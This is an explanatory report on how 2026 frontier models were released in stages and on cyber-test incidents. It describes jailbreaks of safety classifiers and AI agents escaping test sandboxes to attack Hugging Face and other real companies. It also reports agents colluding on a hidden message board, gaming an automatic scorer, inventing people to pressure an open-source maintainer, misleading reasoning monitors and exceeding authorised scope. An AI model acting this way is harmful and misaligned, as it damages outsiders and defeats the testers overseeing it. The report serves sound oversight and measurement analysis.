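In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to cyber defenders and companies that provide critical software. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), only a handful of organisations had access at first because Anthropic thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. By early June the programme had grown to roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*.

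On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model as Fable 5 for everyone and, with its cyber safeguards lifted, as Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners only. Fable 5's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous requests. If they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

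In April Anthropic said it hoped eventually to offer a model this capable to all its users, provided it could develop safeguards that reliably prevented misuse. In June its evidence that the safeguards were strong enough came from people trying to break them. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a *universal* jailbreak unlocks a whole range of forbidden behaviour. Outsiders who were offered a bounty by Anthropic found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Another partner sent harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test but didn't complete one.

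If all those bounty hours were alike and independent, the 3/*n* bound would put the discovery rate below one universal jailbreak per 333 hours, with 95% confidence. But Anthropic said Fable 5 was open to hundreds of millions of people, who together might well spend more than 333 hours attacking it on the first day. Once one person finds a universal jailbreak, others can copy it. Anthropic said it probably couldn't prevent every universal jailbreak, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale. It also began keeping 30 days of customer data to help with this.

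### Two orders in June

A week before Fable 5 came out, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The order expressly does not create a mandatory licence.

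Nobody seems to have based the 30-day maximum on how long it takes to test a model. A rejected draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Because the order as worded sets only a maximum, a developer could give the government one day.

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter containing the order. The order was an export control, a restriction on passing sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality,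 so it switched off both models for everyone.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger. The concern turned out to come from a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was routine defensive work. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

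One report of a jailbreak can justify acting before anyone gets hurt, because a jailbreak works on every copy of a model, much as a software fault like Pony.ai's can affect a whole fleet. But Pony.ai's crash revealed a fault in its own software. If Anthropic's tests are right, anything attackers lost when Fable 5 was switched off was still available from another company's model or an older Anthropic model.

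Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 was available again the next day.

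An attacker who can keep trying may get past a classifier that blocks 99% of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, a hundred attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. A hundred blocked requests from one account ought to attract attention. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one.

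### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. At the government's request, it first released them only to a small group of "trusted partners" whose names it had given to officials. The group numbered about 20, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The Next Web (2026) called this the first time an American company had launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list.

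The agencies still had more than a month to design the scheme that the executive order described. The New Indian Express noted in *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* that the White House had said little about which models the scheme would cover. The limits on OpenAI's release also seemed inconsistent with those on Anthropic. OpenAI's partners were all based in the United States, but their overseas employees could use the new models. Two weeks earlier, the government had barred Anthropic's foreign staff from using one of the company's own models.

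One reason OpenAI gave for releasing GPT‑5.6 Sol in phases was that thresholds for cyber capability can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest of the three models, did not reach "Critical", a level of cyber capability defined in the company's own risk framework. Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but didn't assemble a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI had also used over 700,000 hours of graphics processor time to run automated searches for universal jailbreaks.

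OpenAI said the preview would test whether the safeguards held back misuse and whether legitimate users could still get their work done. Twenty vetted partners are a fairly good test of whether legitimate users can work, since they will soon complain if the model keeps refusing ordinary requests. But they provide very little evidence about misuse. Officials and OpenAI picked them because they were unlikely to attack anyone, so the absence of misuse was to be expected even if the safeguards were weak. To test the safeguards against misuse, OpenAI had to rely on hired testers, who continued attacking them during the preview.

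The public got GPT-5.6 within two weeks. The administration approved the launch after more testing and meetings, according to an Axios report cited in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026). The White House and the Commerce Department didn't reply to questions from Reuters, so it's unclear what test results officials required before approving the launch.

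### Astra and Argon

OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, did reach the Critical level, as the company announced on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later, OpenAI began giving the model to a limited set of organisations and said in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that paying ChatGPT users would get it "over the coming days". So OpenAI apparently planned a shorter first stage for Astra than for GPT-5.6, even though it rated Astra as more dangerous. It relied more on limiting what the public could do with the model. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI plans to offer less restricted access through a separate programme, Daybreak.

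Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had meant to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised. Choosing the first users carefully would have been a poor remedy, because a model that exceeds its instructions can do so for a well-meaning bank as easily as for a criminal. OpenAI had particular reason to worry, since its models had escaped from a test environment and reached outside systems that summer. It still released another model from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol, which Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, lists among the models that came out in the last days of September.

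Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and gave it first to vetted cyber defenders. According to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, they got it through the company's Fairwind programme, which restricts access to approved teams and forbids them to share or resell it. BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* reported that Google planned to use their feedback to strengthen the safeguards and to widen access once it thought the model robust enough. Google did not say when that would be or what test result it would require.

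The cyber defenders were the first people outside Google to get Argon, but thousands of Google's own employees were already using it by then. Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled* mentions agents that found ways to save memory across the company's data centres, and others that were rewriting large amounts of its code.

The first stage lasted 13 days. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers could all use the model.

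### What opened each gate

| Model | First outside users | Stated reason for the limit | What widened access | Observed incident rate cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Cyber defenders and critical software providers | Risk of cyberattacks | More partners over time; a public model of the same class after new safeguards | None known |
| Claude Fable 5, after the 12 June order | Nobody until 1 July | A reported jailbreak | New classifier, CAISI tests, government consent | None; a test block rate of over 99% |
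| Claude Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners | Cyber safeguards lifted | Government approval, from 26 June, for some US organisations | None |
| GPT-5.6 | About 20 approved partners | Government request; uncertainty about its capabilities | More testing, meetings, government approval | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | A limited set of organisations | Critical cyber capability | A planned delay of days; refusal of advanced cyber requests | None known |
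| GPT-6.1 Astra | No public release | Strayed beyond its authorised scope in tests | Not widened | None known |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Vetted cyber defenders | Risk of misuse | Google's judgement that it was robust enough | None known |

None of the figures in Anthropic's posts on the launch and return of Fable 5, or in OpenAI's on the GPT-5.6 preview, is a rate of harm per user, session or task. The closest is Anthropic's figure that a safeguard intervenes in under 5% of sessions. Many of those interventions stop harmless requests, and the figure excludes the harmful requests that the classifiers miss, which a regulator would most want to count.

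### Compared with a road permit

Like AI releases, driverless cars in California have no set maximum injury rate. But California does require a minimum mileage, which at least gives a company time to discover faults such as stalling in the rain. None of the 2026 announcements commits a developer to a minimum number of sessions or tasks before the next stage. The first stage ended when the developer or the government was satisfied, or when a few days had passed.

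A self-driving car that can handle more situations qualifies for more roads, whereas a model that is better at finding software flaws starts with fewer users. This makes sense because the worry with the car is mainly that it will drive badly, while the worry with the model is mainly that someone will use it to do harm. Good performance is therefore not enough to justify a wider release of the model. The developer also has to show that people can't get at its dangerous capabilities, and the evidence for that comes mostly from people paid to attack the model.

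Tests like these can partly make up for the lack of an incident rate. A company can attack a safeguard thousands of times in a week without hurting anyone, whereas a driverless-car company can't stage thousands of real collisions. But the results depend on the attackers' skill, and a determined criminal may try something they didn't. A safeguard's success one week is also weak evidence that it will hold the next, because people keep inventing new jailbreaks, whereas pedestrians don't look for ways to make a driverless car fail.

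The limits are crude measures of exposure. San Francisco's proposed cap on the number of cars would also limit the miles driven, because a car can drive only so far in a day. Capping the number of partner organisations usefully limits who could misuse a model, but it hardly limits how much the model does. Twenty partners might have twenty users between them or twenty thousand, and each user might leave several agents running overnight.

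The standard also shifts as other companies release models. Part of Anthropic's case for Fable 5 was that rival models could already do what the Amazon researchers had made it do. This is a good argument for any single release, since withholding a model achieves little if attackers already have an equally capable one. But if every developer relied on this argument, each could justify releasing a model as capable as its rivals' models, and nobody would be responsible for the total risk.

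### Who should choose the first users?

The GPT-5.6 preview combined safety testing with government selection of customers. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", TechCentral reported. OpenAI accepted the customer list as a short-term step but objected to making it the normal procedure, because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners.

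The loss to defenders is the most practical of these objections. The executive order tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. Such organisations are easy to overlook in a list of 20, and outsiders couldn't check whether they were included because OpenAI didn't publish the names.

Security experts were harsher about the order against Fable 5. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research. He found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones, and said that almost nobody in his field thought the order had a factual basis. His opinion matters because most of the other evidence that the jailbreak was harmless comes from Anthropic. The National's *OpenAI acquiesces to White House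 AI worries about GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that at least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics also wrote to the government with their concerns. It also quotes John Coleman of the free-speech group FIRE, who fears that a few people will control a powerful means of expression without democratic accountability.

The government can reply that the developers had warned of the danger. The investor David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, recalled that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came to Washington in April and in effect described Mythos as a cyber weapon. Sacks saw some truth in that description. Anthropic then released a model of the same class to the public with safeguards as the main protection, so officials had good reason to take a reported bypass of those safeguards seriously. A State Department spokesperson told The National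 that protecting critical technologies is compatible with American dominance in them.

That justifies an urgent investigation better than it justifies the order. The government gave Anthropic no written evidence, and it based the limit on nationality, which Anthropic couldn't check. Nationality also has little to do with whether someone will commit a cyberattack. Anthropic also argued that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but it had warned at launch that some jailbreaks were bound to appear.

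Developers have their own reasons for limiting who gets a model first. Tulsee Doshi, who leads work on the Gemini models, told CNBC that starting with a small group gave Google more confidence and got a strong defensive tool to defenders as soon as possible. During early testing, Argon found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide, which Google says earlier frontier models had missed. This kind of head start is useful if defenders can repair their systems before attackers get a comparable model. Thirteen days may be enough to write a patch for the hospital software, but it's probably too short for every hospital to install it. After that, unpatched hospitals depend on Argon's safeguards and on no other developer releasing an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

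Companies aren't neutral either when they choose who gets access. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are all Glasswing partners, so they got early use of a model that smaller competitors couldn't buy. The government at least answers to voters and may know which customers pose a threat. But it was fighting Anthropic in court over the military use of AI when it blocked the company's models, and some observers suspected that it was singling Anthropic out. Published criteria would make favouritism by companies or the government easier to spot.

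Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want a regular process. Anthropic goes further and supports giving the government a legal power to block unsafe releases, provided that the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. A power like that would need a rule about which findings are serious enough. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has begun drafting a scale for jailbreaks that asks four things:

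- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

The Amazon technique, as Anthropic describes it, would score very low on the first of these. If the government and the developers agreed in advance which scores justify withdrawing a model, neither side would have to improvise. The developers shouldn't set those scores alone, because they have a financial interest in keeping their models available. Anthropic published its proposal on the day it got permission to switch its two best models back on, and it and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations approaching a trillion dollars.

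## What happened when AI tests reached live systems in 2026?

Staged release limits who may use a model, but a model can harm outsiders even when only testers are using it. Between January and July 2026, AI agents taking security tests for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) got onto the live internet and attacked, or tried to attack, people and companies unconnected to the tests.

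These tests measure how well a model can break into computers. The tester gives the model a mock target and usually switches off the classifiers that would block such a request from an ordinary customer, to find out what the model can do at its most dangerous. This is safe only if the model can't reach real systems.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most damaging case came from one of OpenAI's own tests. In July, OpenAI was measuring the cyber capabilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each agent worked in an isolated test environment with no direct internet access and could fetch software packages only from a server inside OpenAI's research network, but the agents used that server to get out of the environment.

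From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, they ran their own code in 41 places on Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, used someone's account on another platform, and took control of parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

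OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. On 26 May its staff saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led them to the ExploitGym agents, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over the package server, so they shut it down and rebuilt it. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight.

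Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, after an alert about its own systems led it to stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

OpenAI invited outsiders to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly alone in its environment, had used an unsanctioned message board to work together, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

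OpenAI says the agents were looking for answers to the test, but the investigators' findings suggest that this was not their only goal. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) writes that agents found a cheat for the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept it. The investigation covered only 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident, so it left out the warnings in May and June.

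The test itself made cheating more likely, because an agent that works for hours on a task it can't solve has plenty of time to look for another way to get the points. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

### Tests built by Irregular

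OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. All three incidents happened in test environments built by Irregular, a contractor that assesses models for security risks before release. Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

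In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Over four runs, it obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In the second incident, Mythos 5 put harmful software on a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it in about an hour. Mythos 5 then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company. In the third, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application but stopped once it concluded in its written reasoning that the target was real.

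Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had contacted by 30 July had noticed anything. Anthropic found the incidents by searching the records of 141,006 test runs. In August it discovered that the search had missed some runs with internet access. These contained a fourth incident, which happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

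Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had been misinformed about their surroundings. It withdrew much of this defence in an assessment published on 9 September. Its researchers had restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and added clues that the internet was real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to reckless behaviour and to biased reasoning about whether the targets were real.

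Rerunning the tests also undermined the most encouraging result. In July, Anthropic had taken some comfort from the fact that the research model stopped its attack, because it was the newest of the three models. When the researchers reran that case, the model continued the attack in most runs, so the original stop may have been luck. A single run, whether it ends well or badly, is weak evidence of what a model would usually do.

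The Record reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each said their models had reached the public internet during tests by the contractor Irregular, and each blamed a misconfiguration for the attacks that followed. Because one contractor's mistake let all three companies' models reach the internet, their reports are not independent evidence about how AI models behave.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the problem came from a single test scenario, in which engineers chose a company name without realising it matched a real website. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the first three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular also says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, but doesn't give the number of simulations or incidents. Anthropic's first search found incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about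 1 in 23,500. The two figures can't be compared directly, because Irregular counts only its own advanced simulations, while Anthropic counts every cyber test run it searched in which Claude could have obtained internet access.

### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

AISI, the British government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately left its agents connected to the internet because they needed to download tools and AISI wanted them to have what a human attacker would have. It was comparing an existing mock computer network with a new one, using seven models over 122 runs. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Its virtual machines kept the agents away from the rest of AISI's systems, but there was no comparable protection for systems outside AISI.

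On 28 July AISI's security team noticed data leaving through a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. They then reviewed the records and found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs since 25 July, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by a Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into an open-source project. The agent invented several people and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it inside an isolated environment, where it could do little damage. Another agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

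AISI found no resulting harm, though it says some actions had a limited effect and several attacks failed only because somebody was vigilant. It reported the activity to GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left and notify the users they had contacted.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, was not at all surprised by the attacks, given that AISI had left the internet open and the classifiers off. AISI replies that both choices were common practice and had seemed acceptable with earlier models, but concedes that it should have reconsidered them sooner. It also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it wasn't clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction. Some prompts wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution, but this can't fully explain the behavior, because some agents went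 outside the task even when they had everything they needed to solve it.

### What the 8.2% measures

Agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of the 122 runs, or 8.2%. If the runs were independent and alike, the 95% confidence interval would be about 4% to 15%. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total, an average of 0.16 per run across all runs and 1.9 per run among the 10 with any.

The runs weren't alike, because the result depended heavily on the model:

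| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 |

The 8.2% rate partly reflects how many times AISI chose to run each model. If all 122 runs had used Mythos 5, about 25 would be expected to include an unsanctioned action. Without Mythos 5, there would have been 79 runs, only one of which included such an action. The five models with no unsanctioned actions had 44 runs in total, which is weak evidence that they would not take them, since the 3/*n* upper bound on their rate is about 7%.

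The runs were also not independent. Some agents reused what earlier ones had left on GitHub, so one unsanctioned run could lead to another, and the true uncertainty is wider than 4% to 15%. The figure per run is even less informative because it counts one agent's connected steps as separate events.

Neither number is a rate for ordinary use, because ordinary customers don't ask a model to break into a network, and they get a version with its classifiers on. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. OpenAI built a new test after the July break-in and found that agents attacked out-of-bounds infrastructure over 100 times less often when run with the instructions and software that surround its public products. This doesn't justify dividing 8.2% by 100, because OpenAI's preliminary result is for its own models on ExploitGym, while most of AISI's cases came from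 an Anthropic model on a different task.

Anthropic gave several models the same simulated exercise, which could only be solved by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Because the task was the same, the gap is some evidence about how the models differ, though the rates don't describe ordinary use. The newer models also acted only after stating, correctly, that the exercise was a simulation.

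### What isolation should guarantee

An isolated test environment has to protect outsiders as well as the tester, no matter how hard the program inside tries to escape. AISI's agents could reach the public from inside their virtual machines and never tried to break out.

The simplest thing to measure is whether a connection is open, which a tester can do by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to run cyber tests with no internet access by default, to allow only the connection to the model itself, and to verify this before every evaluation. Such a check should have caught the mistake in Irregular's environments. It would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the agents escaped through a service they were supposed to use.

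Somebody has to attack the environment to find that kind of weakness. Anthropic tells testers to have the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second isolated environment. If the model fails in 1,000 independent attempts, the 3/*n* bound puts its chance of escaping below 0.3% per attempt. But testers may then run a model thousands of times, and at a 0.3% escape rate they could expect 15 escapes in 5,000 runs. They would need about 290,000 failed attempts to be 95% confident that the chance of any escape in those 5,000 runs is below 5%.

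That calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because a model told to escape will presumably try harder than one working on its assigned task. It is too optimistic in another, because once one of OpenAI's agents found a way out, others could learn of it from the message board, so the chance of escape didn't stay the same from run to run. After OpenAI rebuilt its package server in July, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, but an agent succeeded about 35 hours later.

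Since no barrier is certain to hold, testers also need to know how quickly they would notice a breach. In 2026 it took them between three days and about seven months:

| Case | Start | Discovery | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6, Irregular's environment | January | August | Anthropic collected records for METR |
| Three other Claude models, Irregular's environments | April at the earliest | 24 July | Anthropic searched its records |
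| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | An alert at OpenAI and matching credentials |
| AISI's agents | 25 July | 28 July | AISI's general network monitoring |

Irregular explains that monitoring is difficult because a test of hacking skill consists mostly of behaviour that looks like hacking, so ordinary security software constantly raises the alarm. A monitor has to distinguish targets that belong to the test from those that don't. Anthropic therefore wants every prompt to list what is in and out of scope, and the monitor to have the same list so that it can stop any run that goes out of scope.

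Companies can test their monitors on past incidents. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its own cases. But both companies built these systems knowing what had gone wrong, so the results may make the systems look better than they are. Another set of Anthropic's monitors, which review a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors treated this as true. Such statements can't affect a monitor that checks where the network traffic goes.

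There is still a case for giving some tests internet access. Irregular argues that real attackers use the internet, so a sealed test may underestimate what they could do with a model, and the public would face that danger after release. This is a reasonable argument for limited access to specified sites but a poor one for an open connection, especially in a test like AISI's, where the agents needed the internet mainly to download tools. AISI now plans to restrict which parts of the network its agents can reach and to require a justification before giving them any internet access.

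### Pauses and restarts

After the incidents, all three organisations cut back their testing and then had to decide when to widen it again. This was in effect a staged scheme, but they had not agreed on the gates beforehand.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it began its review. The internal ones resumed once it had moved its riskiest tests to stronger isolation and installed a classifier that blocks attempts to escape. By 31 August it had also let outside testers resume, on these conditions:

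- The test runs in a hardened environment, without internet access unless Anthropic and the tester have assessed whether they can reliably catch and stop a model that strays.
- The tester has looked for weaknesses in the environment and confirmed that the task is solvable.
- The prompt states the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet".
- A monitor watches each run, alerts a person if the model goes out of scope, and ends the exercise.

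Anthropic had also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Most of it had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments were still on hold pending a manual review or a better classifier.

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym altogether on 20 July and cut off its research environments' outside connections. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the break-in, along with models derived from it. It now decides case by case whether work can restart, and requires environment and network limits, suitable prompts, monitoring and review. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This is close to a stopping rule, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. In June, by contrast, staff saw the warning signs and let the test continue.

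These conditions all concern equipment and procedure rather than incident rates, which makes sense when one breach can affect many outsiders and a week without incidents proves little. But the companies wrote the conditions themselves and judged whether they had met them. OpenAI's restart on 7 July shows the risk in this. The company resumed testing two days after discovering a serious breach, and agents were back on the internet within a day of the restart.

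An independent review could provide a check. Anthropic has signed an agreement giving METR wide access to its records and staff for eight weeks, with an option to extend. Investigators at OpenAI had six days. AISI also plans to have METR review its incident. However, Anthropic resumed outside testing without waiting for METR's findings and before it had found out why its models behaved as they did.

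According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI paused some training in August and restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites. The company said it would resume when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

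## Why is there no agreed denominator for AI incidents?

To set a maximum incident rate for their restarted tests, OpenAI and Anthropic would have needed an agreed measure of how much their agents had done, comparable to miles driven for cars. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) calls the lack of such a measure the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. If reported AI harms double in a year, the count alone doesn't show whether the systems are failing more often, people are using them twice as much, or people are reporting more of what goes wrong.

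### Six candidates

| Unit | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Users | How many people have access and use it | How much each one uses it; one may ask a question a week and another may run agents all night |
| Sessions | Separate conversations or runs | Length; a session may last ten seconds or ten hours |
| Tokens | The pieces of text a model reads and writes | Consequences; a long essay may be harmless, while a one-line command can delete a database |
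| Tasks | Pieces of work, which is what customers want | Size; nobody has agreed where one task ends and the next begins |
| Actions | Steps such as running a command or sending a message | Harmful advice, which needs no action; also the difference between reading a file and moving money |
| Agent-hours | Running time, added up over all copies | Speed; a faster agent does more in an hour, and a waiting one does nothing |

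Santoro suggests that hospitals could similarly count every output of an AI system, every decision in which a clinician responds to one, or every patient encounter in which a system is active. A single stay can trigger hundreds of outputs that no clinician sees, so the same number of harmed patients gives a far lower rate per output than per encounter. He adds that each choice implies a different view of who is responsible. Better record-keeping would let hospitals count the decisions, but to know whether AI caused the harm, they would still need to compare patients treated with and without it.

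Adoption figures don't provide a denominator either. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, yet nobody knows how many individual hiring decisions AI influences.

### Two systems, opposite rankings

Suppose a regulator is comparing two invented systems over the same month:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 12 | 8 |
| Sessions | 1 million | 0.4 million |
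| Actions | 50 million | 80 million |
| Incidents per million sessions | 12 | 20 |
| Incidents per million actions | 0.24 | 0.10 |

A has 40% fewer incidents per session than B, but B has 58% fewer per action than A. The ranking reverses because B averages 200 actions per session and A averages 50.

Which system is safer depends on what B's extra actions achieve. If B does four times as much useful work in a session, the rate per session makes it look less safe than it is. But if B needs 200 actions for a job that A finishes in 50, the rate per action is misleading, because a customer with one job to do faces a higher risk with B. The regulator would have to compare incidents per unit of work, which requires agreeing on the size of a task.

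The difference in incidents per session could also be due to chance. If both systems had the same true rate per session, B would still have at least 8 of the 20 incidents about 19% of the time. Ten times as much data would reduce that doubt, but the rankings would still disagree if the observed rates stayed the same.

Developers also decide what counts as an action in their logs. Suppose 60 million of B's actions are file reads, which A's developer doesn't log. Leaving them out raises B's rate to 0.4 per million actions, so A looks safer on both measures. A regulator would have to define an action before comparing companies. Otherwise, a developer could lower its rate by splitting each step into smaller ones.

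### Why AI use is harder to count than driving

A general-purpose model has no operational design domain to keep its uses reasonably similar. Suppose its incident rate is 1 per million chat sessions and 100 per million sessions in which it acts as an agent. If agent sessions grow from 1% to 10% of use, the overall rate rises from about 2 per million to about 11, even though neither kind of session has become more dangerous. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) therefore treats exposure as part of what an evaluation measures rather than as a later correction. For an AI model, that would mean a separate rate for each kind of use.

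Counting users or sessions also leaves out many of the people at risk. The victim of a deepfake (a realistic fake image, video or recording of a person) may never have used the software that made it. Santoro asks whether the denominator for deepfakes should be the number of files, of people exposed to them, or of situations in which they could do harm.

Other harms appear late, which makes a fast-growing product look safer than it is. If use doubles every six months and a harm takes six months to be discovered, dividing this month's reported incidents by this month's use gives half the true rate.

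Rates suit misuse less well than accidents, because an attacker looks for a weak point and then keeps using it. Ten million harmless sessions lower the measured rate without making the next attack harder. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate trends in harm per unit of exposure for several kinds of misuse. They couldn't do this for cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't declare what they are doing and failed attacks go unreported. They managed it for voice-cloning fraud only by using the general population at risk as the denominator, when the number of people criminals targeted would have been more useful.

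The 3/*n* bound is also unreliable when every copy of a model has the same flaw. A universal jailbreak may cause no incidents in a million sessions and then thousands in a week once somebody finds it.

Finally, many incidents go unnoticed, as some of the break-ins by Anthropic's models did. Suppose A's developer detects 80% of incidents and B's detects 30%. The true totals would then be about 15 for A and 27 for B. A would be safer per session and per action, and B's apparent advantage would come from poor monitoring.

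### What incident databases count

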